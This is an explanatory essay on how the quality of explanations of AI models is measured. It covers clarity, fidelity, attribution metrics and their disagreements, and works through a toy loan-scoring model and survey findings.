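# Measuring the quality of AI explanations: why clarity has no general metric and why the best explanation depends on its use

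## What an explanation of an AI model is and what is asked of it

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Models are usually hard to understand because they are so large. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a common neural network for labelling pictures, has about 50 million learned parameters and carries out about ten billion arithmetic operations on a single image. An engineer can inspect all of these numbers and still not know why the network labelled a picture as it did. Other models are opaque because the companies that own them keep them secret. An explanation gives a person something smaller to work with, such as a short list of rules, a ranking of the facts that most affected the output, or a similar case that had a different outcome.

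Producing explanations has proved easier than telling good ones from bad. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers that each introduced a new explanation method. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence that the method worked, and a fifth tested it with users. Judging explanations is hard partly because "good" covers several properties, and an explanation can have one without another.

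### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, call the model that makes the predictions the task model. Real task models are too large to print, so take a toy one. A bank decides on loans from three yes/no features, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no: steady income (I), savings (S) and a missed payment in the past (M). The model computes

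score = 4I + 2S − 3M + 2IS

and approves at 6 or more. The last term is an interaction: it adds two points only for applicants who have both steady income and savings. Three yes/no features allow eight different applicants.

| Steady income | Savings | Missed payment | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | −3 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 2 | refuse |
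| no | yes | yes | −1 | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 4 | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | 8 | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | 5 | refuse |

The applicant in the bottom row has steady income, savings and a missed payment. The score is 4 + 2 − 3 + 2 = 5, one point short, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant sees only the refusal and asks why.

### Built in or added afterwards

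The bank could publish the formula. Markus and colleagues call this explainable modelling, in which developers build a task model that people can read directly and that serves as its own explanation. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which accompanies a model that people cannot read, without changing it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for readable models wherever a decision seriously affects someone's life. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that draws on more than 130 factors. She compares it with a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts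 no arrest for everyone else. Because the list is itself the model, it cannot misdescribe how the model works. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County.

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the task model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the person who relies on it cannot tell whether a given case is one of them. The toy loan model is an exception, since the rule "approve applicants with steady income, savings and no missed payment, refuse the rest" reproduces all eight decisions and is easier to read than the formula. Rudin would say that the bank should then use the rule instead of the formula.

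But a claim that a model is readable still has to be checked. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the words of its input. Several researchers treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflect how the model reaches its output. Markus and colleagues also note that a deep decision tree, nominally a readable model, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

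Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and criminal records. Language models are a harder case, and developers have mostly trained them first and tried to explain them later. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead built the explanation into Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Just before the output, they inserted a layer of labelled concepts drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The layer's contributions add up exactly to the score of each candidate word. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Building in the explanation therefore seems to reduce performance only modestly, at least at this size. However, some of each prediction can still pass through a part of the layer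 that has no human labels.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model, and a local one covers a single output. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use the search for the features that govern galaxy formation as an example of when global explanation is needed, and a rejected loan application as an example for local explanation. A person can apply a global explanation to a single case, but Markus and colleagues warn that it will be less accurate for that case than a local one. With a readable task model, the distinction is unnecessary because the model itself provides both kinds of explanation.

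### Three kinds of explanation

A model-based explanation is a simpler model that stands in for the task model. Markus and colleagues describe researchers who extracted a decision tree to predict the risk of type II diabetes, and could then see how age affected the result and how patients of different providers compared. For the loan applicant, a global explanation of this kind is the earlier rule that the bank approves people with steady income, savings and no missed payment, and refuses everyone else. A local explanation can be shorter, such as the rule that the bank refuses anyone who has missed a payment. This matches the table, where the highest score with a missed payment is 5.

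An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the SHAP method, which bases these numbers on Shapley values from game theory, a way to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the output is the payout. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

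An applicant with none of the three features has a score of 0. Steady income adds 4 points if it comes before savings and 6 if it comes after, because the interaction term then applies. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the average is 5. Savings adds 2 or 4, for an average of 3. The missed payment subtracts 3 in every order. The contributions are therefore +5 for steady income, +3 for savings and −3 for the missed payment, which add up to the applicant's score of 5.

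*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) describes a requirement called local accuracy, which means that the attributions plus the starting value must equal the model's output. A second requirement is that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. The third is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's attribution must not fall. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three.

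An example-based explanation presents a typical case, a training case that strongly influenced the model, or a counterfactual. A counterfactual is a changed input, close to the real one, for which the model would have given another output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refused a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 a year but would have lent to the same person on £45,000. One can find a counterfactual by changing inputs and watching the output, without understanding the model's internals.

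The counterfactual explanation for the applicant in the toy example is that without the missed payment, the score would have been 8 and the bank would have approved the loan. This is the only counterfactual, because only one of the eight possible applicants gets a loan. Real models usually allow many counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues think that several diverse ones will often help more than the single closest one.

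So the applicant could receive a rule, three numbers or one sentence about a missed payment, and all of them would be true. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluation, also lists explanations through human-understandable concepts, which Steerling-8B provides, and explanations in free text.

### Interpretability and fidelity

Markus and colleagues require an explanation to have interpretability, meaning that people can understand it, and fidelity, meaning that it describes the task model accurately. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A print-out of all 50 million parameters of ResNet would be perfectly accurate but useless to a reader, while a false explanation can be very easy to understand.

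Their scheme divides interpretability into clarity and parsimony. Clarity means that the explanation is unambiguous, giving a single rationale for each case and similar rationales for similar cases. Suppose the bank issued its policy as three separate rules, refusing people without steady income, people without savings and people with a missed payment. An applicant who fell under all three would have three rationales for one refusal, so the explanation would lack clarity. For some kinds of explanation, Markus and colleagues found no metric of clarity. Parsimony means that the explanation is short and simple.

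Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, adopted this scheme and added a third part, broadness, which is how generally an explanation applies. They took the idea from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who showed that the explanations people consider good are simple and broad. For example, "The bank refuses anyone who has missed a payment" applies to four of the eight possible applicants, so it is broader than a remark about this applicant's score, which applies only to them.

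Fidelity also has two parts, soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound if its claims about the model are true, and complete if it contains enough to work out the model's output for a given input. The missed-payment rule is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't cover people with a clean record. The full approval rule is complete for the decision but not for the score.

The attributions are a subtler case, because a reader might take +5, +3 and −3 for fixed points and apply them to other people. The reader would then give someone with steady income and nothing else a score of 5, while the formula gives 4. The reader would still correctly predict a refusal, but only because the threshold is 6. If the bank had set it at 5, the reader would have predicted an approval where the model refuses.

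Three more terms recur in the literature. Continuity requires that nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs receive nearly identical explanations, and Markus and colleagues treat it as part of clarity. Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output using the explanation. Plausibility is how far an explanation agrees with what people expect, whether or not it is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with fidelity. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that is unrelated to how the model made the prediction. This may be worse than an explanation the judge finds odd, because the judge has no reason to doubt the convincing one.

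None of this vocabulary is standard. Gilpin and colleagues use "completeness" for roughly what Markus and colleagues call fidelity. In work on attributions, "completeness" can mean that the numbers add up to the change in the output, so the loan attributions are complete in that sense but not in Gilpin's. Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" for the rule that an attribution must not fall when its feature contributes more, while Dembinsky and colleagues use it to mean that repeated runs of a method yield the same explanation. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that a property one paper calls robustness may be called stability or even fidelity in another. Two papers that both report high fidelity may therefore have measured different things, and readers have to compare the formulas to find out.

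### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how much they involve people and how realistic the task is. The least expensive level, which they call functionally grounded, involves no participants. The researcher instead chooses a proxy metric such as the depth of a decision tree, a computed score that stands in for a quality people would have to judge. The number of conditions is another proxy. The full approval rule has three conditions and the counterfactual changes one, so the counterfactual scores better, but the count does not show whether applicants find it easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore think proxies are most appropriate where earlier experiments with people have validated them, though they also accept them for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

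In human-grounded evaluation, the next level, lay people do simplified tasks. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and a new input (a direct test of simulatability), or work out what would change the result for a given input and output. These experiments don't require expensive experts, but the choice of task matters a great deal. For example, a participant who knows the loan threshold and treats the three attributions as fixed points will predict all eight decisions correctly but get four of the eight scores wrong. If the test covers only decisions, this participant will appear to understand the model perfectly.

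Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the people who would use it, on the work they would use it for. For example, doctors make diagnoses with it, or students get hints on their homework and then take a test. The bank might check whether loan officers catch more mistaken refusals. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the comparison to include explanations written by humans, since doing better than no explanation is a low standard. This level gives the strongest evidence that an explanation works for its intended use, and it takes the most time and money.

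Even a good result at this level does not establish an explanation's fidelity to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' performance nor their judgement of an explanation should count as evidence of its fidelity.

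## Which properties of explanations have metrics

Users can do well with a false explanation, so researchers who care about fidelity have to measure it without relying on users. Markus and colleagues looked for metrics for every property in their scheme, including fidelity. In their summary, they single out clarity as lacking metrics, but it lacks them only for some kinds of explanation, and most of the gaps they found concern other properties.

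### Eight gaps

Markus and colleagues sorted explanations into seven classes. For each class, they judged whether a property is satisfied by definition, can be measured with a general metric, or has no metric.

| Class of explanation | Clarity | Parsimony | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable task model | satisfied | measurable | satisfied | satisfied |
| Model-based, global | satisfied | measurable | satisfied | measurable |
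| Model-based, local | no metric | measurable | satisfied | measurable |
| Attribution, global | satisfied | satisfied | no metric | measurable |
| Attribution, local | measurable | satisfied | no metric | measurable |
| Example-based, global | satisfied | satisfied | no metric | no metric |
| Example-based, local | no metric | satisfied | no metric | no metric |

Eight of the 28 entries are gaps. Four are in completeness, two in clarity and two in soundness. Five of the eight are in the two example-based rows.

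The entries marked "satisfied" rest on argument rather than measurement. A global explanation gives everyone the same account of the model, so it cannot give two similar applicants different accounts. Subhash and colleagues set aside the stability of global explanations for the same reason. Markus and colleagues allow one exception, for models that offer several rationales for a single case, such as the bank's three overlapping refusal rules. The exception should probably cover more cases than they allow. Suppose the bank explained its policy by describing two typical refused customers, one without steady income and one with a missed payment. An applicant with both problems would resemble both, and would again have two rationales for one refusal.

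The one "measurable" entry for clarity is based on continuity, a metric that covers only the half of the definition about similar cases. The other half, which requires a single rationale, has a metric only for sets of rules. Each half therefore has a metric for only one kind of explanation, and no metric covers both.

The completeness gap for attributions is different. Markus and colleagues argue that attributions are never complete, because they only partly describe the model. No metric measures how incomplete they are. The reader who took the loan attributions as fixed points got every decision right but only half of the scores, and one could report either figure as the completeness of the attributions.

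It is hard to accept that example-based explanations have no metric for soundness, at least in the case of counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the model can run the changed case and see whether the output changes. The loan applicant's counterfactual passes this test. Markus and colleagues group counterfactuals with typical cases and influential training cases, and write that they know of no evaluation methods for this class.

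Markus and colleagues' 2020 search missed some existing methods. Dembinsky and colleagues later collected 25 papers that measure how small a change a counterfactual makes, and 15 of those date from 2020 or earlier. These papers measure parsimony and plausibility, so they don't fill the soundness gap. Markus and colleagues had chosen not to do a systematic review because the field's terms were too inconsistent for a focused search, so "no metric" in their results means that they found none.

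### A misplaced tick for clarity

Zhou and colleagues published a similar table a few months later, organised by metric. They listed 17 metrics or families of metrics and ticked the properties that each one measures. Their table has no mark for "satisfied by definition", so a property without ticks may need no metric. Completeness of model-based explanations is an example, since a model always supplies enough to compute an output.

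Zhou and colleagues found that metrics for model-based and example-based explanations mostly measure parsimony, while those for attributions mostly measure soundness. They asked for more work on clarity, broadness and completeness. They also listed two metrics for example-based explanations, one for how well the chosen examples represent the data and one for how diverse they are.

Markus and colleagues mistakenly tick clarity for the level of agreement, which is the percentage of cases where a model-based explanation gives the same output as the task model. They trace this measure to *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017), which uses it only for fidelity. That paper treats unambiguity as a separate property, measured by the number of cases that satisfy two rules at once, summed over all pairs of rules, and the number of cases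 that satisfy at least one rule.

The loan example shows that agreement with the model does not measure clarity. If the bank approves everyone to whom none of its three refusal rules applies, the rules match the model on all eight applicants, an agreement of 100%. But four of the applicants fall under two or three rules at once, so they have more than one rationale for their refusal. The single rule "approve everyone" is perfectly unambiguous because it covers all applicants without overlap, but it is wrong about seven of the eight.

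Another row of the table covers two different properties that share the name sensitivity. Zhou and colleagues cite two papers for it and describe it as the degree to which insignificant changes in the input affect the explanation, so a low value is good. But Markus and colleagues report that one of those papers defines sensitivity as a requirement on attributions, that a feature must get a non-zero number if changing it changes the output. In the scheme that both surveys use, the first meaning belongs under clarity and the second under soundness, so the row's single tick cannot be right for both.

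### Twelve properties, seven or four

In another review, Nauta and colleagues divide quality into twelve properties. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) checked which of the twelve a developer could compute with available software. It found 17 toolkits containing 86 metrics.

| Property | Meaning | Metrics in the toolkits |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | how true the explanation is of the model | several |
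| Completeness | how much of the model's behaviour it covers | few |
| Consistency | whether the same input always gets the same explanation | few |
| Continuity | how stable it is when the input changes slightly | several |
| Contrastivity | how well it separates this outcome from others | few |
| Covariate complexity | how complex its features and their interactions are | none |
| Compactness | how short it is | few |
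| Composition | its format and structure | none |
| Confidence | whether it includes probabilities | none |
| Context | how relevant it is to the user's needs | none |
| Coherence | how far it agrees with what people know and expect | several |
| Controllability | how far the user can interact with it | none |

Five of the twelve properties have no metric in any toolkit. Le and colleagues think that some of these, such as context and controllability, are better evaluated through user studies than scored automatically.

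Clarity is not one of the twelve properties. Subhash and colleagues reduce the twelve to four, which also don't include clarity: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity (explanations are equally good for different groups of people). Dembinsky and colleagues have seven properties, again without clarity. Two of them, parsimony and plausibility, concern how people understand the explanation. The other five are technical: fidelity, continuity, consistency, efficiency and coverage (every input or output gets an explanation).

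Dembinsky and colleagues treat clarity as part of plausibility but classify its metrics under other properties. They put the overlap between rules under parsimony and the number of cases the rules cover under coverage, and they treat continuity as a separate technical property.

The change matters most for continuity. Markus and colleagues consider an explanation hard to understand if it changes sharply between similar cases, while Dembinsky and colleagues consider it unreliable. The latter argue that explaining has two stages, in which a method first produces facts about the model and a person then interprets them, and that continuity can be tested at the first stage. This is sensible up to a point, because a method that gives nearly identical applicants opposite explanations is defective no matter who reads them.

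But once continuity has moved, the remaining metrics for understanding mostly measure an explanation's size and how well it fits what people expect. An explanation can do well on both and still be ambiguous. The bank's three refusal rules are short, and each is what an applicant would expect, yet together they are ambiguous. The newer review lists no gap called "clarity", but nobody has filled the one that Markus and colleagues found.

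### The largest count so far

The review by Dembinsky and colleagues, published in its final form in January 2026, is the most thorough count available. They searched three databases for surveys, most recently on 15 January 2025, then traced the surveys' references to the papers that proposed the metrics. They read 866 papers in full and kept the 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one. Only six of the 362 came directly from the database search. They did not look for later papers citing the ones they found, so the count reflects the field at about the start of 2025.

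The 362 papers contain more than 400 metrics, which the reviewers merged into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups measure fidelity, and three more partly measure it. Twelve measure plausibility, two measure coverage, two measure consistency, and one measures efficiency.

Of the 41 metrics, 25 apply to attributions. Researchers have used 15 on example-based explanations, 11 on model-based ones, 6 on concept-based ones and 2 on explanations in ordinary language. Dembinsky and colleagues think 15 others could be adapted to text, but they found no reports of anyone doing so. This gap matters because people get written explanations when they ask a chatbot why it gave an answer.

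The evaluation of example-based explanations has improved a good deal, though unevenly, since Markus and colleagues reported that they knew of no methods for it. Ten of the plausibility groups apply to examples, and many of these test whether a counterfactual is realistic, for instance by its distance from real cases in the data. Dembinsky and colleagues also report that every type of explanation now has at least one metric for each of their seven properties, but they include metrics that nobody has yet tried on the type in question.

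### What the counts leave out

A large number of metrics can be a sign of disagreement. Efficiency has one group of metrics because researchers agree to measure it by timing the computation. Fidelity has at least 18 because, as Dembinsky and colleagues note, there is no universally accepted way to quantify it. A universally accepted metric would improve the measurement of fidelity and make most of the others unnecessary.

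The groups also vary widely in size. The largest, which compares explanations with known or human-made answers, has 119 papers, while eight groups have only one each. The median is five. These figures show how many papers proposed a version of an idea, not how often people use it or how well it works. A paper that changes the distance formula in an old metric adds to the count, even though it doesn't let anyone measure a new property.

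Even well-established metrics rarely have a threshold for what counts as good enough. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) drew eleven criteria from fifteen surveys, all measurable in some way, but found no threshold for any of them. A researcher can therefore show that one method scores higher than another, but not that either is good enough. Three years later, Dembinsky and colleagues still found few thresholds. They suggest comparing an explanation with a random one, which sets a very low minimum.

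The same metric can also give very different values in different software. Le and colleagues tested infidelity, a score for attributions where lower is better. They explained a model's output for one image with three attribution methods, then scored each explanation with the metric's original code and with three toolkits on their default settings. Integrated Gradients, one of the three methods, scored 1.21 with the original code, 2.36 with InterpretDL, 5,735 with Captum and 24,780 with Quantus.

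Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the toolkits altering the image differently by default. All four programs produced the same ranking of the three methods, but the gaps between scores varied widely. The worst method's score was about 200 times higher than the second best's in Quantus, and about 5% higher in Captum. The comparison used a single image, so the agreement on ranking may not hold in general. Because the values differ this much, a published infidelity score is meaningless unless the paper also names the software and its settings.

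Finally, some methods produce explanations by optimising the same metric that researchers later use to judge them. Many programs that search for counterfactuals look for the smallest change to the input that alters the output. These programs will do well on a metric of how small the change is, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that the score is then no longer a reliable test.

### Evaluation cards

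Better reporting would help with several of these problems. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reviewed eleven surveys and found that papers often introduce a metric without stating which property it measures or in what setting its results are valid. Few papers test how stable the metric is, and authors seldom mention when two metrics disagree. Some metrics have a definition but no code.

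One proposal is that every paper with a new metric include a standard card, modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish to document AI models. The card would name the property that the metric measures, cite the definition used, and state which of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation the metric belongs to and for what kinds of model and data the results hold. It would also list the metric's assumptions, link to any code and summarise the tests of the metric itself. If the metric conflicts with another, the card would state which property should take priority in the intended use, and why.

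The most useful entries on the card are probably the known failures and what Gipiškis and Kurasova call gaming risk, meaning how a method could score well without being any better. Their sample card covers a common fidelity metric, which removes the features that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. A method could game this metric by choosing features whose removal makes the image look unnatural, because the strange input would lower the model's confidence whether or not those features had mattered to the original output. The metric can also mislead when features are correlated, because the model can use a correlated feature that hasn't been removed.

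A card for the level of agreement would have exposed the misplaced tick for clarity. Whoever filled it in would have had to cite a definition of clarity and explain how an explanation could score 100% without being clear. The three refusal rules are an easy example. Cards would not settle which properties matter or, Gipiškis and Kurasova say, whether one paper's "faithfulness" means the same as another's "fidelity". The two researchers want workshops to try the cards first, and they expect authors to fill them in most reliably if peer reviewers require it.

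## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

Fidelity has more metrics than any other property of explanations, mainly because researchers can measure it without a reader. Anyone who can run the task model can change an input and compare the new output with what the explanation implies. A computer can easily repeat this thousands of times.

However, such tests check single claims rather than the whole explanation, because nobody has the true explanation of a large model to compare it with. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, argues that as long as "explanation" has no precise definition, there is no true value for an explanation to match. Every fidelity metric therefore depends on a decision about what the explanation claims. That decision matters even for the toy loan model, whose formula anyone can read.

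### Agreement between outputs

A model-based explanation, which researchers often call a surrogate, produces outputs of its own, so testers can compute its level of agreement with the task model:

agreement = cases in which both give the same output ÷ all cases tested

The rule "refuse anyone with a missed payment and approve everyone else" matches the loan model on five of the eight possible applicants, or 62.5%. The rule "refuse everyone" matches on seven, or 87.5%, although an applicant can't learn from it which factors matter. A high percentage is easy to reach when one outcome is common, so it means little unless it is compared with the score of a rule that always predicts that outcome.

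For a local explanation, only agreement near the case in question matters. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model around a single case. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) gives the quantity that LIME minimises:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the task model and g is the simple one. L measures how far g departs from f, with weights π that count nearby cases most, and Ω measures g's complexity. Someone has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance, and a simple model that fits well in a small neighbourhood may fit badly in a larger one.

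Even perfect agreement shows only that an explanation matches the model's outputs, not its reasons. Suppose that among the bank's real customers, steady income and savings always go together. The rule "approve applicants with savings and no missed payment" would then agree with the model on every customer without mentioning income, which affects the score more than savings do. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) cites a similar result from Guidotti's experiments, where rule-based explanations failed to recover all the relevant features as the number of features grew. Guidotti concluded that high fidelity scores can be misleading.

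### Removing features one after another

Attributions produce no outputs, so testers have to use the task model to test them. Most metrics remove features from the input and record how the output changes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the best-known pair, deletion and insertion. In deletion, the tester removes features from highest to lowest attribution and plots the model's output after each step. A steep early fall means the most influential features were ranked highest, so a small area under the curve is good. In insertion, the tester starts with all features removed and restores them in the same order, so a large area is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

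To try this on the refused loan applicant, let 0 stand for "removed". The applicant's Shapley values are +5 for steady income, +3 for savings and −3 for the missed payment. A cruder method is to remove each feature separately from the full application and record how far the score falls. Removing steady income lowers the score from 5 to −1, a fall of 6. Removing savings lowers it by 4, and removing the missed payment raises it by 3, so the "removal values" are +6, +4 and −3.

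Both attributions rank the features in the same order, so they produce the same deletion curve (5, −1, −3, 0) and the same insertion curve (0, 4, 8, 5). A metric that uses only the ranking gives them the same score, although they assign different values to two of the three features.

### Checking the sizes of the numbers

An attribution satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every group of n features, their attributions add up to the fall in the model's output when all n are removed at once.

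| Features removed | Fall in score | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of removal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Savings | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Missed payment | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Income, savings | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Income, missed payment | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Savings, missed payment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The Shapley values pass for all three features together and fail for single features, while the removal values do the reverse. Both fail for pairs. The interaction term causes these failures because it adds two points for having both income and savings. Removing either feature eliminates those two points, so the removal values count them twice, whereas the Shapley values split them between the two features.

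Each attribution is sound for a different purpose. The Shapley values show how the five points divide among the features, and the removal values show what happens if one feature disappears. Someone who mistakes one for the other will believe something false about the model.

Exact equality almost never holds for a real model, so researchers usually report a correlation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes one such metric, faithfulness correlation. The tester removes random groups of features, all of the same size, and correlates the drop in the model's output with the sum of the removed features' attributions. For the loan applicant, the correlation is above 0.99 for both attributions, with single features and with pairs, so it barely distinguishes them, although the exact test does.

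Infidelity, the score that varied so widely between toolkits, does take account of size:

infidelity = average of (sum of the removed features' attributions − fall in output)²

The general formula also allows partial changes, for which it multiplies each attribution by the size of the change. Which attributions score better depends on the removals the tester chooses. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the removal values score a perfect 0 and the Shapley values score 0.67. If the tester instead draws evenly from all seven groups in the table, the Shapley values score 0.57 and the removal values score 1.14.

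Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which a different explanation scores best on each of three metrics. Their model has four yes/no features and outputs 20 when all are present. One metric is infidelity. The other two test a selected set of features, here the two with the highest attributions. Comprehensiveness is how much the output falls when the tester removes the selected features, and sufficiency is how much it falls when the tester removes all the others instead.

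| Attributions of the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics test different claims rather than imperfectly measuring the same quantity, so better metrics would not necessarily agree. An attribution can mean that removing a feature lowers the output by a certain amount, or that the top features are enough to support the output, and a reader can't tell which from the numbers alone. The tester therefore has to settle what a user will take the explanation to mean before choosing a metric. The loan example supports their view, since the metrics disagree even though every calculation is exact.

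### What counts as removed

In the loan model, 0 is an ordinary value for every feature. A pixel has no value that means "absent", so testers replace it with black, an average colour, a blur or random noise. Researchers call this replacement the baseline.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) reports deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the baseline, so a developer could pick the baseline that favours a particular method.

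They also proved that the problem arises in the simplest models, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so methods that report this product, such as Integrated Gradients, get the best possible deletion score. Adding random noise to a feature changes the output by the weight times the noise, so methods that report only the weight do best.

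The baseline also changes what an attribution means. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for choosing the reasons that a refused applicant receives. It calculates Shapley values relative to an approved applicant instead of an empty application. In the toy example, the only approved applicant has steady income, savings and no missed payment. The refused applicant differs only in having missed a payment, so the Shapley values become 0 for income, 0 for savings and −3 for the missed payment. With an empty application as the baseline, steady income had the largest value, which does little to explain why the bank refused.

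Sufficiency tests can go wrong in the same way. An empty loan application scores 0, and the bank refuses it. If a tester keeps only the applicant's steady income, the score is 4 and the bank still refuses, so the tester could report that steady income is a sufficient reason for refusing the loan. Every selection of features passes this test except the one that keeps income and savings but leaves out the missed payment.

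### Unrealistic inputs

Gipiškis and Kurasova warned that an unnatural input can by itself lower a model's output. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, demonstrated this with VGG-16, another image classifier. They removed pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heatmap over the image, and then at random. The metric treats a faster drop in output as the sign of a better explanation, and at first the output fell faster with random removal than with Grad-CAM.

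The likely reason is that random removal scatters isolated dots over the image, while Grad-CAM's top pixels form a solid patch. Wang and Wang checked this by removing random pixels from within the area that Grad-CAM ranked highest, which lowered the output more than either of the original procedures. Both the position of the pixels and their isolation therefore contributed to the fall, and a deletion score mixes the two. This gives methods whose top pixels are scattered an advantage unrelated to fidelity.

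*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that a deliberately wrong attribution method called Fake-CAM outscored leading methods on existing metrics.

Insertion's rankings changed much less when Picard and colleagues tried 11 baselines on 14,000 explanations, but this stability is weak evidence of reliability. They found that about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the images were far from realistic. Insertion begins with an image that is all baseline, and its rankings are stable because it favours methods that restore a recognisable image quickly.

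A good baseline would remove information and keep the image realistic, but none of the existing baselines that Picard and colleagues tested did both. They instead generate an image that produces no activity in the model's second-to-last layer and use it as the baseline. This improved the trade-off, but every model needs its own baseline, which probably makes scores harder to compare between models.

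### Redundant features and retraining

Gipiškis and Kurasova also warned that correlated features can mislead removal tests. Suppose a bank accepts either a payslip or a tax return as proof of income, and an applicant sends both. Removing only one document doesn't change the decision, so both removal values are zero. A reader would conclude that neither document matters, even though removing both leads to a refusal. Shapley values handle this case better because they give each document half the credit.

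One response to unrealistic inputs is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester removes the highest-ranked features from all the data, trains a new model on what is left and measures how far its accuracy falls. The altered inputs are no longer unusual for the new model because it was trained on similar ones. Wang and Wang point out that this takes a lot of computation, since the tester must train another model for each number of pixels removed.

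A more serious problem is that ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the original. In the earlier bank example, customers have either both steady income and savings or neither. If the tester removes income and retrains, the new model can use savings instead and be just as accurate. Income would then appear unimportant, although removing it from the original model lowers the applicant's score by six points. ROAR measures how much information about the outcome remains in the data once the feature is removed. That helps when choosing which data to collect, but an applicant wants to know about the model that made the decision.

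### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating a test whose answer they know in advance. They generate data from a rule they choose, or build a model that follows one, and check whether the explanation recovers the rule. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) tested nine widely used methods on artificial cases like these and found significant limitations. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), another benchmark with designed tests, most metrics can only rank methods against each other because true attributions are not available.

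But knowing the formula does not settle which explanation is correct, since the loan formula supports both the Shapley values and the removal values. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) similarly argues that gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly, are the wrong reference for methods that divide the output among the features.

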